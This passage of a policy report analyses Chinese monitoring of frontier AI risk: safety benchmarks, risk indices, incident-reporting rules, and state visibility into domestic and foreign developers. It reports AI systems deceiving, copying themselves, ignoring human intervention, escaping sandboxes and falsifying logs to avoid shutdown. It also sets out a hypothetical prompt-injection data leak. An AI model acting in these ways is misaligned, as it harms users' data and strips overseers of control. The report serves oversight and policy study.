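The laboratory's claim that all recent frontier models were in the green and yellow zones was too broad, because it tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the stronger o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were already on the market. CAICT later cited worrying behaviour by o3 and Claude Opus 4 in other researchers' tests. The laboratory also left out its own models.

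### What changed by February 2026

The second round covered 13 models, and this time most were Chinese: two from Alibaba, two from ByteDance and one each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. The foreign models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's small open model Gemma 3. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer abroad, had no model in the round.

Liu and colleagues made the cyber tests more realistic, adding 17 scenarios for a total of 32 environments. They found that models with better general reasoning did better at hacking exercises. Agents often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. They consistently failed the hardest exercises, which required long planning or complicated analysis of unfamiliar software.

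Britain's AISI saw stronger abilities. It reports that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and models differ. But an official who relied only on the Shanghai report might have thought expert-level hacking was some way off, even though British testers had already seen it.

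The laboratory found that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when just 1–5% of their training examples were misleading. This finding is more useful to regulators than a ranking because it gives them something to inspect. It also makes Wang Zhiwei's call for regular tests of contaminated training data look urgent. The data checks in the filing standard might not catch such examples, because they screen for content such as pornography or subversion, which an example that teaches a model to deceive people might not contain.

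The results for agents were mixed. Some began to behave unsafely when they stored memories or built their own tools, and reminding them to be safe helped only superficially. The laboratory also watched agents built with OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and didn't find that their interactions made them less safe. That result is mildly encouraging, though agents would probably behave differently where they could gain more by breaking the rules.

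Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. One training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. In another experiment, having AI attackers and defenders take turns led to more successful repairs of software weaknesses. Developers might find these remedies easier to use than the risk scores.

Officials would struggle to tell from the summaries of the first round and the update whether models had moved from the yellow zone to the red. The update's summary table has no column for zones, unlike the 2025 version, and its introduction doesn't assign any. The laboratory also didn't update its assessment of biological and chemical risks, where the first round had left the most doubt.

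### Beijing's wider but shallower benchmark

In February 2026, Beijing-AISI and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a test that covers far more subjects. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, complain that earlier tests, including Shanghai's, concentrate on known dangers and reuse too much old data. Their own benchmark has 94 risk dimensions in 20 groups, which they call pillars:

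- Seven pillars cover fundamental safety, such as privacy, illegal use and agents that ignore human instructions.
- Five cover robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks.
- Eight cover particular industries, among them healthcare, finance and education.

The breadth is useful, but only one of the 20 pillars covers catastrophic and existential risks. If an overall score weighted the pillars equally, a model that scored zero on that one would lose only 5% of the marks. Thirty of the 94 dimensions concern familiar harmful content, such as hate speech and privacy violations, much of which the filing standard already covers.

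Tong and colleagues tested 22 models and published a safety ranking of 18. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and the DeepSeek and GPT families matched them or came close. Gemini and Llama models were less consistent. Claude's first place is more believable because the Beijing institute had no obvious reason to favor an American company.

The researchers then used five kinds of jailbreak to try to bypass the models' safeguards. Llama models had looked safe when asked harmful questions directly, but their failure rates rose several-fold under attack and, in some cases, by orders of magnitude. Claude models resisted the attacks well and occasionally gave fewer harmful answers than they had to direct questions. Testing without jailbreaks would have missed this difference.

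Nearly all the models did well on fundamental and industrial safety but worse on autonomous agents, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. Some agents were so fixed on a goal that they ignored a human who tried to intervene. Others used deception in strategic games without being told to. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models more to avoid forbidden words and topics than to think about the consequences of their actions. That would fit a regulatory system that tests mostly for content.

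The clearest comparison is between two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The Speciale version, which DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the base model on several measures. The two share an architecture, so the extra training is the likely cause. Tong and colleagues suggest more broadly that stronger reasoning often inevitably reduces safety. One pair of models is too little evidence for that, and Gemini 3 Flash was safer than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fundamental tests, so developers can improve reasoning and safety together.

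A ranking also can't show whether any of the models is safe enough, because the top model in a dangerous group is still dangerous. Zeng Yi, the institute's head, seems to recognise the need for absolute limits. He co-wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference that calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. CAICT staff, including Hu Naying, contributed to it. The report also describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood", which may be why ForesightSafety Bench ranks models without setting red lines.

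### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs a third set of tests, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 developers in China and abroad. Concordia is independent of the state, but it has joint frameworks with the Shanghai laboratory and Z.AI, so it isn't entirely separate from the organisations it might test.

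For each area, a capability score measures what a model can do, and a safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. A risk index combines them. A simplified version (not Concordia's own formula) would be

risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100)

A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90 would have a risk index of 8, while a weaker model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 50 would have a risk index of 30. A very capable model can therefore have a low risk index, as the GPT and Claude families did in all four areas in 2025.

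Concordia found that the highest risk index had risen in every area over the previous year:

| Area | Rise in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The top score for exploiting software weaknesses rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at finding errors in biological protocols. Safeguards hadn't kept up. In one test, only 40% of the models refused more than 80% of dangerous biology questions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning of loss of control.

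These results are compatible with Shanghai's green rating for cyberattack, because a zone covers a wide range of abilities and a model can become much more dangerous without leaving it. A monitoring system needs both an index, which shows such changes better, and zones, which come with a recommendation about what to do.

Concordia also agrees with the two laboratories that reasoning models deserve special attention, but the three describe the problem differently. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests, only reasoning models received yellow results for deception and self-replication. Beijing's DeepSeek comparison suggested that extra reasoning made a model less safe. Concordia found that reasoning models were about as safe as others but much more capable, which still raises their risk. Concordia's explanation is based on the most models and is probably the best starting point.

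The trend became less uniform in 2026. In May, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia ran a much more alarming headline, which said that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had passed a "key threshold".

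A severalfold rise is far larger than anything in the first report. Part of it may come from new tests or scoring in version 2.0, so the old and new figures may not be comparable. Such indices are also very sensitive to safety scores near the top of the scale. In the simplified formula, if the first model's safety fell from 90 to 70, its risk would triple from 8 to 24 with no change in its capability. And a model that passes a threshold on Concordia's platform hasn't necessarily crossed one of the Shanghai framework's red lines, which would call for suspending its release. Still, the rise probably isn't just an artefact, because capabilities had grown quickly in the meantime and Chinese officials were giving more prominent warnings about the same risks.

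### How hard did the testers try?

In the July 2025 round, the Shanghai laboratory could access closed models only through their developers' public APIs, and the companies can withdraw that access. It couldn't retrain the models, inspect their internals or turn off the safeguards that companies had built into their services. An outsider might find that a model refuses to help with a weapon but be unable to tell how useful its help would have been.

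The laboratory had better access to open models because it could download them. It ran most of them on eight Nvidia A100 chips. It tested Meta's largest Llama and the DeepSeek models, the leading Chinese open models of the time, through vendors' interfaces, probably because these models were too big for its equipment. More computing power might therefore improve Chinese monitoring faster than another list of risks would.

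Tse and colleagues point out that asking a model ordinary questions shows only the minimum it can do. To estimate the worst case, testers have to modify the model's weights and see which abilities emerge. The researchers recommend this for open-weight releases. It is expensive and somewhat risky, because the tester may create a more dangerous model than the original. But if testers don't do it, a criminal group might be the first to discover those abilities.

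Limits on test length also matter. In the laboratory's general agent tests in 2025, a model could exchange at most 75 messages with its environment. This limit saves money and makes results easier to compare, but an attacker with a stolen company password wouldn't stop after 75 messages. The laboratory used good testing software, from Britain's AI Security Institute, but it is unclear how much time and effort it put into getting the best performance out of each model.

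Beijing-AISI has released ForesightSafety Bench on a public website, which lets other researchers check its work. Developers can also train on the questions, either deliberately or because the questions end up in web data. A better score might then reflect memory instead of safety, so a sensible tester would publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. Scores can also be misleading when models recognise that they are being tested.

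All three sets of results are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. A model that copies itself in a Shanghai test has that ability, at least in similar conditions, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time or been prompted poorly.

### Have the results delayed a release?

There is no clear public case of a test result from Shanghai or Beijing delaying a model. The timing would make this difficult, because the Shanghai laboratory chose from models that were already available. Its February report appeared about two months after the date of the GPT-5.2 version it tested. The developer of a closed model could still use the findings to improve its safeguards, but many people would already have the weights of an open model.

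Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to an example. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It widened access later and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Concerns about risk evidently slowed the release. But Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, describe it as the company's own staged release and don't mention a regulator's order or a result from a state-backed laboratory.

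Another Chinese company, Moonshot, has instead curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model, AI Safety in China reported in October 2026. Reducing an open-weight model's dangerous abilities can be more useful than delaying its release, because the reduction may last after people download the weights. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

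The laboratories would be more likely to influence releases if they could test models earlier. When a filing involves one of the most capable models, the CAC could let specialists in Shanghai and Beijing use the developer's test accounts for a few weeks. They would still lack the access needed to study a model's worst-case abilities, but they could at least warn of dangers they found before millions of people started using it.

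## Incident reports, vulnerability alerts and emergency plans

When an AI system goes wrong, Chinese officials depend mainly on the company that runs it to tell them. China built most of its reporting channels for hacked servers and leaked data, and AI companies have to report their accidents through these same channels.

### From the company to the authorities

The main duty to report comes from measures on cybersecurity incidents. The CAC issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). They apply to "network operators", which include anyone in China who provides a service over a network, such as a chatbot company.

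Official answers on the news site Huanqiu define an incident as harm to a network or information system, or to its data and applications, that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a human error or a software fault, so a company is not exempt from reporting just because nobody hacked it. If an AI agent misjudged its task and wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would probably have to report it.

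The deadline for reporting an incident is between one and four hours, depending on its severity and the type of organisation, according to Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. The report must include eight elements, among them possible attackers, the route they took and any help the company needs (DLA Piper, 2025). A company that doesn't yet understand what happened may send the first two elements and add the rest later. The deadline for the rest is 24 hours in China Law Library's translation, whereas DLA Piper says only that the company must send it promptly. Within 30 days of the incident's end, the company must also send the authorities a full account of the causes, damage, responsibility and lessons.

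Companies report incidents through the 12387 hotline, a website, email, fax or WeChat. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* lists addresses that belong to CNCERT, so CNCERT staff presumably see the reports first. The CAC coordinates the system nationally, and its provincial offices coordinate it locally. Members of the public can use the same channels, which is useful if a company hasn't noticed an incident or doesn't want to report it.

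Network operators' contracts must also require the firms that secure and maintain their systems to report incidents to them promptly. This rule doesn't clearly cover a firm that only supplies an AI model, so a bank that rents an agent from a start-up would be wise to add the duty to their contract.

These deadlines are short by international standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares several foreign systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California gives developers 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents.

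### AI in the emergency plans and the Cybersecurity Law

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which replaced arrangements from 2005, mentions AI safety once, in a list of subjects that officials should monitor. Zhang and colleagues note that the list also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, and take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the list also includes plant pests and unusual financial movements, so inclusion is fairly weak evidence of how much harm officials expect.

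The plan does not name AI as a type of emergency. It sorts emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents count as accidents, and the CAC, under its Party name, coordinates the response to them. An AI emergency would probably reach the CAC as one of these incidents. But if somebody used AI to make and release a pathogen, the health authorities would deal with the outbreak and the police with the crime, and AI's role might become known only later.

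Under the plan, governments at county level and above issue public warnings or authorise a department or emergency command body to do so. The warnings have four colours, from blue to red. Where phones and broadcasts may not reach people, officials are supposed to bang gongs, blow whistles and knock on doors.

Two of the plan's general rules would be valuable in a frontier AI emergency. Officials must immediately report anything that might grow into a major emergency, even if it doesn't yet meet the grading criteria. They must also decisively step up the response to extreme events that are low-probability but high-risk. This approach to rare disasters seems sounder than that of CAICT's risk matrix, although CAICT was setting priorities in advance and the plan deals with events under way.

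MIIT has a narrower emergency plan for data security incidents in the industries it oversees. The plan applies when somebody causes harm by altering, destroying, leaking or illegally obtaining data. It would presumably cover the theft of a model's weights, but it would not cover a model that resisted shutdown without compromising anyone's data.

China also revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new obligations for developers. The law's older requirement that network operators report incidents is more relevant to a company whose model has just failed.

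### TC260's guideline for AI incidents

Of these documents, only TC260's guide to emergency response for generative AI services deals specifically with AI incidents. TC260 consulted on a draft for about two weeks in December 2024 and adopted the final version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Between the two, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

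The guideline has ten categories of incident, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. TC260 took them from an existing national standard. AI Safety in China concentrates on three types:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal material. TC260 includes AI that shares hacking or data theft techniques.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
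- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overwhelming a service with requests.

To grade an incident, a company considers the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. The result is one of four levels:

| Level | Example | How to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | Immediately |
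| 2, major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data | Immediately |
| 3, significant | | Immediately |
| 4, general | | Routinely |

Before anything goes wrong, the company should form a response team, write plans for different kinds of incident and hold drills. It should then monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. In an emergency, staff should contain the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, notify the regulators and test the service before restoring it. Afterwards they should review what happened and update their plans.

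Most of this resembles ordinary cybersecurity practice, which makes it easier for companies to adopt. The consultancy Trivium China headlined its report *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The headline omits the standard's parts on data and attacks, but it does reflect how much Chinese AI rules focus on content.

### Grading a travel assistant's mistake

A hypothetical travel company runs an AI assistant with two million users, using an open-weight model on its own servers. One morning, the assistant reads a hotel's web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction, and it starts sending users' passport numbers and travel dates to an outside address. The company's software detects the unusual traffic five hours later.

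The attack and the leak belong to different categories, but the leak does most of the damage, so staff should probably treat this as a data incident. They would then grade it:

- **Importance of the service and data:** high, because passport numbers are sensitive and hard to replace.
- **Business loss:** moderate. The company has to stop taking bookings for two days.
- **Social harm:** considerable, since criminals could use the data for fraud, but there is no obvious threat to national security.

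This looks like Level 2, since TC260 gives a mass leak of sensitive personal data as its example. An official might argue for Level 3 because two million people might seem a modest number. Under a grading guide for cyber incidents in the 2023 draft of the reporting measures, a leak had to affect more than 100 million people to reach the top level on numbers alone. Either way, the company has to report immediately. It should suspend the assistant, call 12387 and work out which users to warn.

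In a different version of the story, nobody attacks the assistant, but overnight it uses the company's account to rent a server and copies its model files there. An engineer finds the copy the next morning and deletes it. No data has leaked, customers have booked their holidays as usual, and the server cost 300 yuan.

The copied model would rank very low on TC260's three criteria. It might be a Level 4 incident, which the company could report routinely. It might not count as an incident at all under the CAC's measures, which require harm to a network, its data or its applications. But a specialist in frontier risk would much rather hear about the copied model than about the passport numbers. The case isn't especially far-fetched. AI Safety in China reports that over half of 21 models tended to copy themselves in an uncontrolled way in test scenarios at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

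### The OpenClaw alerts

CNCERT and MIIT's National Vulnerability Database also publish alerts about risky software so that people can protect themselves before an incident occurs. The best AI examples are their warnings about the agent OpenClaw in early 2026. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or essential production data. The vulnerability database's alert described the risk that an agent that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can call on other systems could take unauthorised actions if it were given misleading instructions, poorly configured or taken over by an attacker.

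A software alert is most useful when it identifies a flaw that users can patch. No patch will reliably stop an agent from misunderstanding people, so users have to restrict its permissions and watch what it does. CAICT's industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and shut an agent down as soon as they discovered a risk.

Regulators also restricted OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues see the episode as a limited but real case of AI departing from its user's intentions. It also reflects fairly well on the existing system, because the authorities acted quickly without waiting for a catastrophe or a new law. But OpenClaw was easy to monitor because it was in public use across China, and anyone could install it and see what went wrong.

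TC260 followed with a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes this as a move from ad hoc warnings to more systematic governance. TC260's report is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 then devoted an appendix to agents in version 3.0 of the Framework.

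### The duty to intervene in an agent's behaviour

The guidelines on AI agents deal with intervention more directly. The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued them on 8 May 2026, partly to help the agent industry grow, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

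These duties concern conduct inside the company. The Straits Times mentions no separate duty to report an agent's misconduct to the authorities, so a developer would have to consult the general rules on cyber incidents. The CAC's rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, are similar in this respect. When a user is in serious danger, for example of suicide, the provider must take necessary measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation.

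Chinese researchers have shown in tests that automatic intervention can work. A system from Tianjin University detects mistakes while an agent is working, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each main step.

In another Chinese experiment, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put agents in dilemmas where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. This exposes a weakness in incident reporting, because a company that relies on its agent's own logs might not know it has anything to report.

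### Are these channels fit for frontier risk?

China's incident reports, vulnerability alerts and emergency plans are currently poorly suited to frontier AI risk. TC260's guideline mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control, and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law places no requirements on developers. Most of the triggers concern content, data or network security. They also tend to require actual harm, whereas the most valuable warnings about frontier AI may come from near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to escape or a model hiding an ability from its testers.

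In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. A government monitoring frontier risk would want to know about such an event, but Moonshot probably had no duty to call 12387 unless the event also harmed a network in China.

The reporting rules may also discourage candour. The company's final account has to cover who was responsible, which is reasonable after a careless data leak. But after a failure that nobody understands, engineers may be more forthcoming if they don't expect punishment. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations for this reason, and under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

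They nevertheless think regulators could build on the existing rules to cover more severe threats, and AI Safety in China takes a similar view of the guideline. China already has a hotline, provincial offices and companies with response teams. Adding a category to a TC260 guideline should be much quicker than creating a new agency. TC260 finalized its draft on AI incidents in nine months, while two articles in state media were still arguing against a comprehensive AI law in April 2026.

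This argument is convincing about the reporting channels. The CAC could keep the hotline and ask developers to report certain events whether or not they caused harm, including unauthorised copying, resistance to shutdown and escape from a test environment. It would need staff who understood such reports, perhaps borrowed from the Shanghai laboratory. Otherwise, an official trained to handle network intrusions might record the travel assistant's copy as a 300-yuan billing error.

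Extending the channels would not make companies look for these events. Zhang and colleagues therefore want developers to test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and decide in advance what they will do at each threshold. They also suggest that cloud providers monitor their computers for signs of AI copying itself. The travel company's cloud provider might have noticed the copy before the engineer did, but only if it had known what signs to look for.

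## What the state can see of Chinese and of foreign developers

Chinese reporting rules have little hold on a company in San Francisco. An American developer that offers no service in China doesn't have to call the 12387 hotline, file its models with the CAC or set up test accounts for officials. The Chinese state therefore has much better visibility into domestic developers than into foreign ones. (Visibility here means how much a government can learn about a developer's models, tests and incidents, and by what right or access.) The size of the advantage depends on the kind of information:

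| Information | Chinese developers | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand documents | Strong for public services; weaker for internal models | Almost none if the company offers no service in China |
| Test access | Accounts with moderation on and off during filing; voluntary tests | Commercial interfaces, where the company and its government allow it |
| Model weights | Free download of open-weight models; no routine handover of closed ones | Free download of open-weight models; nothing for the leading closed ones |
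| Staff contact | Frequent, through filing, standards work and private meetings | Mostly conferences and dialogues |
| Incident reports | Compulsory within hours after harm to a network or its data; near misses mostly exempt | Whatever companies, victims and journalists publish |
| Advance notice of releases | Usual for new public services; uncertain for updates and uploaded weights | Public announcements only |

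### Documents, tests and weights

The CAC can demand more than the documents that companies file. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give officials technical help. This could fill some of the gaps in the filings, but the article applies to services, so it does not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and obliges all organisations to support intelligence work, but there is no clear public case of officials using it to obtain a laboratory's test results.

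The penalties for breaking cybersecurity rules have also gone up. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, a commentary by a legal scholar (Zou, 2026), gives the maximum fine under the revised Cybersecurity Law as 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible. These maximums apply when a network operator neglects its duty to protect a network and causes especially serious harm. A laboratory would not face them for failing to disclose a model's dangerous ability that nobody had misused yet.

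The CAC's main power over a foreign developer is to keep the developer's services out of the Chinese market. This is not much of a threat to Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither offers its models in mainland China.

Whether the Chinese state can examine a model's weights depends more on whether the model is open than on which country it comes from. A Chinese institute can download Google's open Gemma 3 and retrain it to look for hidden abilities, but it can't do this with a closed Chinese model unless the developer cooperates. Foreign governments benefit from openness in the same way. American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In 41 attempts to exploit real software, the model never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code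 of its choosing. The best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off.

Because the weights of China's open models are public, the American and British governments can study them about as thoroughly as the Chinese government can, which has no comparable access to closed American models. This is a disadvantage of China's open-weight strategy, although the strategy also lets outside researchers find faults that Chinese officials might have missed.

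### People, accidents and release dates

Chinese officials have many chances to talk to domestic developers. Developers helped draft the filing standard, and a company that wants a filing number may spend weeks answering questions. Officials have much less contact with foreign developers, mostly at conferences and indirectly through government dialogues.

The state's advantage in monitoring domestic developers is weakest for incident reports. A Chinese company must quickly report an AI system that damages a network, but it can usually keep a failed escape attempt to itself. American companies have published several such events. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. The model-sharing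 site Hugging Face reported that OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into its systems in July 2026. It investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, The Straits Times reports.

Chinese officials can even learn about people in China from American disclosures. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found several in a major security product. Martin writes that Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The Chinese police could read this, though Anthropic chose what to include.

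The CAC usually learns of a new public chatbot before launch through filing, but it is less certain to be notified of an update. Foreign companies give Chinese officials no more notice than they give everyone else.

### Whether Beijing uses its power

There is good evidence that Beijing uses its power over AI companies, but much less that it does so to learn about frontier risk. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relays a Reuters report that officials met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting access to China's leading models. The officials also considered using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April, regulators had stopped the American company Meta from completing its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

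All of this concerns who may own or use the technology. The meetings may well have covered dangerous abilities too, since officials who want to restrict a model presumably ask what it can do. But Reuters' sources described the restrictions and no test results.

China has also not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards instead allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. This avoids putting an official in every laboratory. But an outside assessor normally sees only the model that a company submits, whereas a monitor working inside the company might notice a more powerful one that it is using to write code.

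The state has a stake in at least one large developer, ByteDance. State-backed investors have held 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with the right to appoint a director. A director can ask difficult questions at board meetings but is unlikely to read training logs.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026 is a good test of how involved the state was. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while security partners tried the model, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

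Z.AI tested the model on two hacking benchmarks. CyberGym measures how well a model finds and confirms known flaws in source code, and ExploitBench measures how well it turns real flaws into working attacks:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | | 32.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

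GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American models at finding flaws, but well behind them at exploiting those flaws. Even so, its ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its architecture, and that the company hadn't intended such a large gain in exploitation.

GLM-5.3 is an awkward case for the filing system because a regulator looking for new architectures or huge training runs could have missed it entirely. If Z.AI treated the model as an update, the company could have assessed it in-house. Z.AI apparently made the decision to delay on its own. It deserves credit for that, but a more reckless developer could have uploaded the weights on the first day.

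The Chinese government may have first learned of Kimi K3's sandbox escape from the report by Britain's AI Security Institute, unless Moonshot had already seen similar behaviour and told the authorities.

That last possibility is hard to assess because outsiders know little about private briefings. Z.AI may have shown officials its hacking scores weeks before the announcement, and some of its security partners may have had links to the government. Companies may also talk freely to the CAC about dangerous abilities in informal conversations, but it is equally possible that these conversations are mostly about political content and chips. Outsiders don't know how often officials ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, whether they get them in writing or whether one agency passes them to another. The meetings with Alibaba and ByteDance became public only because people talked to a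 reporter, so there have probably been others.

### Substitutes for access to American models

Chinese officials can't inspect the leading American models, so they have to rely on what others publish and on the tests they can run from outside.

System cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests, abilities and safeguards, are among the most useful sources. They often cover tests that no outsider could run, such as those on a version of the model without safeguards. But the developer writes them and can leave out anything that would help a competitor or embarrass the company.

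Public papers and outside testers' reports are a useful check. NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), from a Chinese cybersecurity company, relays the results of a simulated attack on a business network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed all of it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A Chinese official could learn from this that Mythos was a real advance without using it.

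Second-hand knowledge also picks up errors. NSFOCUS's timeline of similar models lists a "GPT-4o Cyber" for April 2026, which is probably a mistake because GPT-4o dates from 2024. This error does little harm, but an error in a score could lead defenders to work on the wrong problem.

Press reports can include information that companies don't announce, such as private disputes and government decisions. They come out quickly but often rely on anonymous sources, and reporters seldom have the technical detail that a tester needs.

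State-backed laboratories have tested American models directly through commercial interfaces, but the companies have made this more difficult. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. The bans evidently do not block all access, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report of February 2026 covered GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the bans still make testing less dependable, since a company can close a suspicious account halfway through an experiment.

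A newer obstacle affects even a tester with a working account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of frontier models, as well as distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system sent such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its limits on frontier model development would "not be visible to the user". Loud complaints from Western researchers led the company to change how it enforced these limits within about two days, but it kept the limits in place.

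Rerouting can seriously distort a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 can complete 40%, and that the classifiers divert nine requests in ten. A tester who didn't notice would measure

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

and conclude that the new model was hardly better than the old one. A tester who had read the system card would at least know to be suspicious of the result.

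The most capable hacking models were never on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of a few dozen organisations that included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders in a limited preview, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

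One Chinese response has been to build something comparable. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, argued in June that China must have its own Mythos and warned of a second era of "one-way transparency" in cybersecurity. *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (网易智能, 2026) reports 360's claims that its Tulongfeng system matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and has found 3,432 flaws. Regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The share may be low only because checking takes time.

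A domestic equivalent gives officials some idea of what a foreign model might do to Chinese networks. It also gives the regulators who confirm the flaws it finds direct evidence of what a Chinese system can do. But 360 built Tulongfeng from models, expert knowledge and a database of vulnerabilities, so it may fail at tasks that Mythos can do. Officials also can't use the comparison to learn about abilities of Mythos that nobody at 360 has thought of.

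### The US order of June 2026

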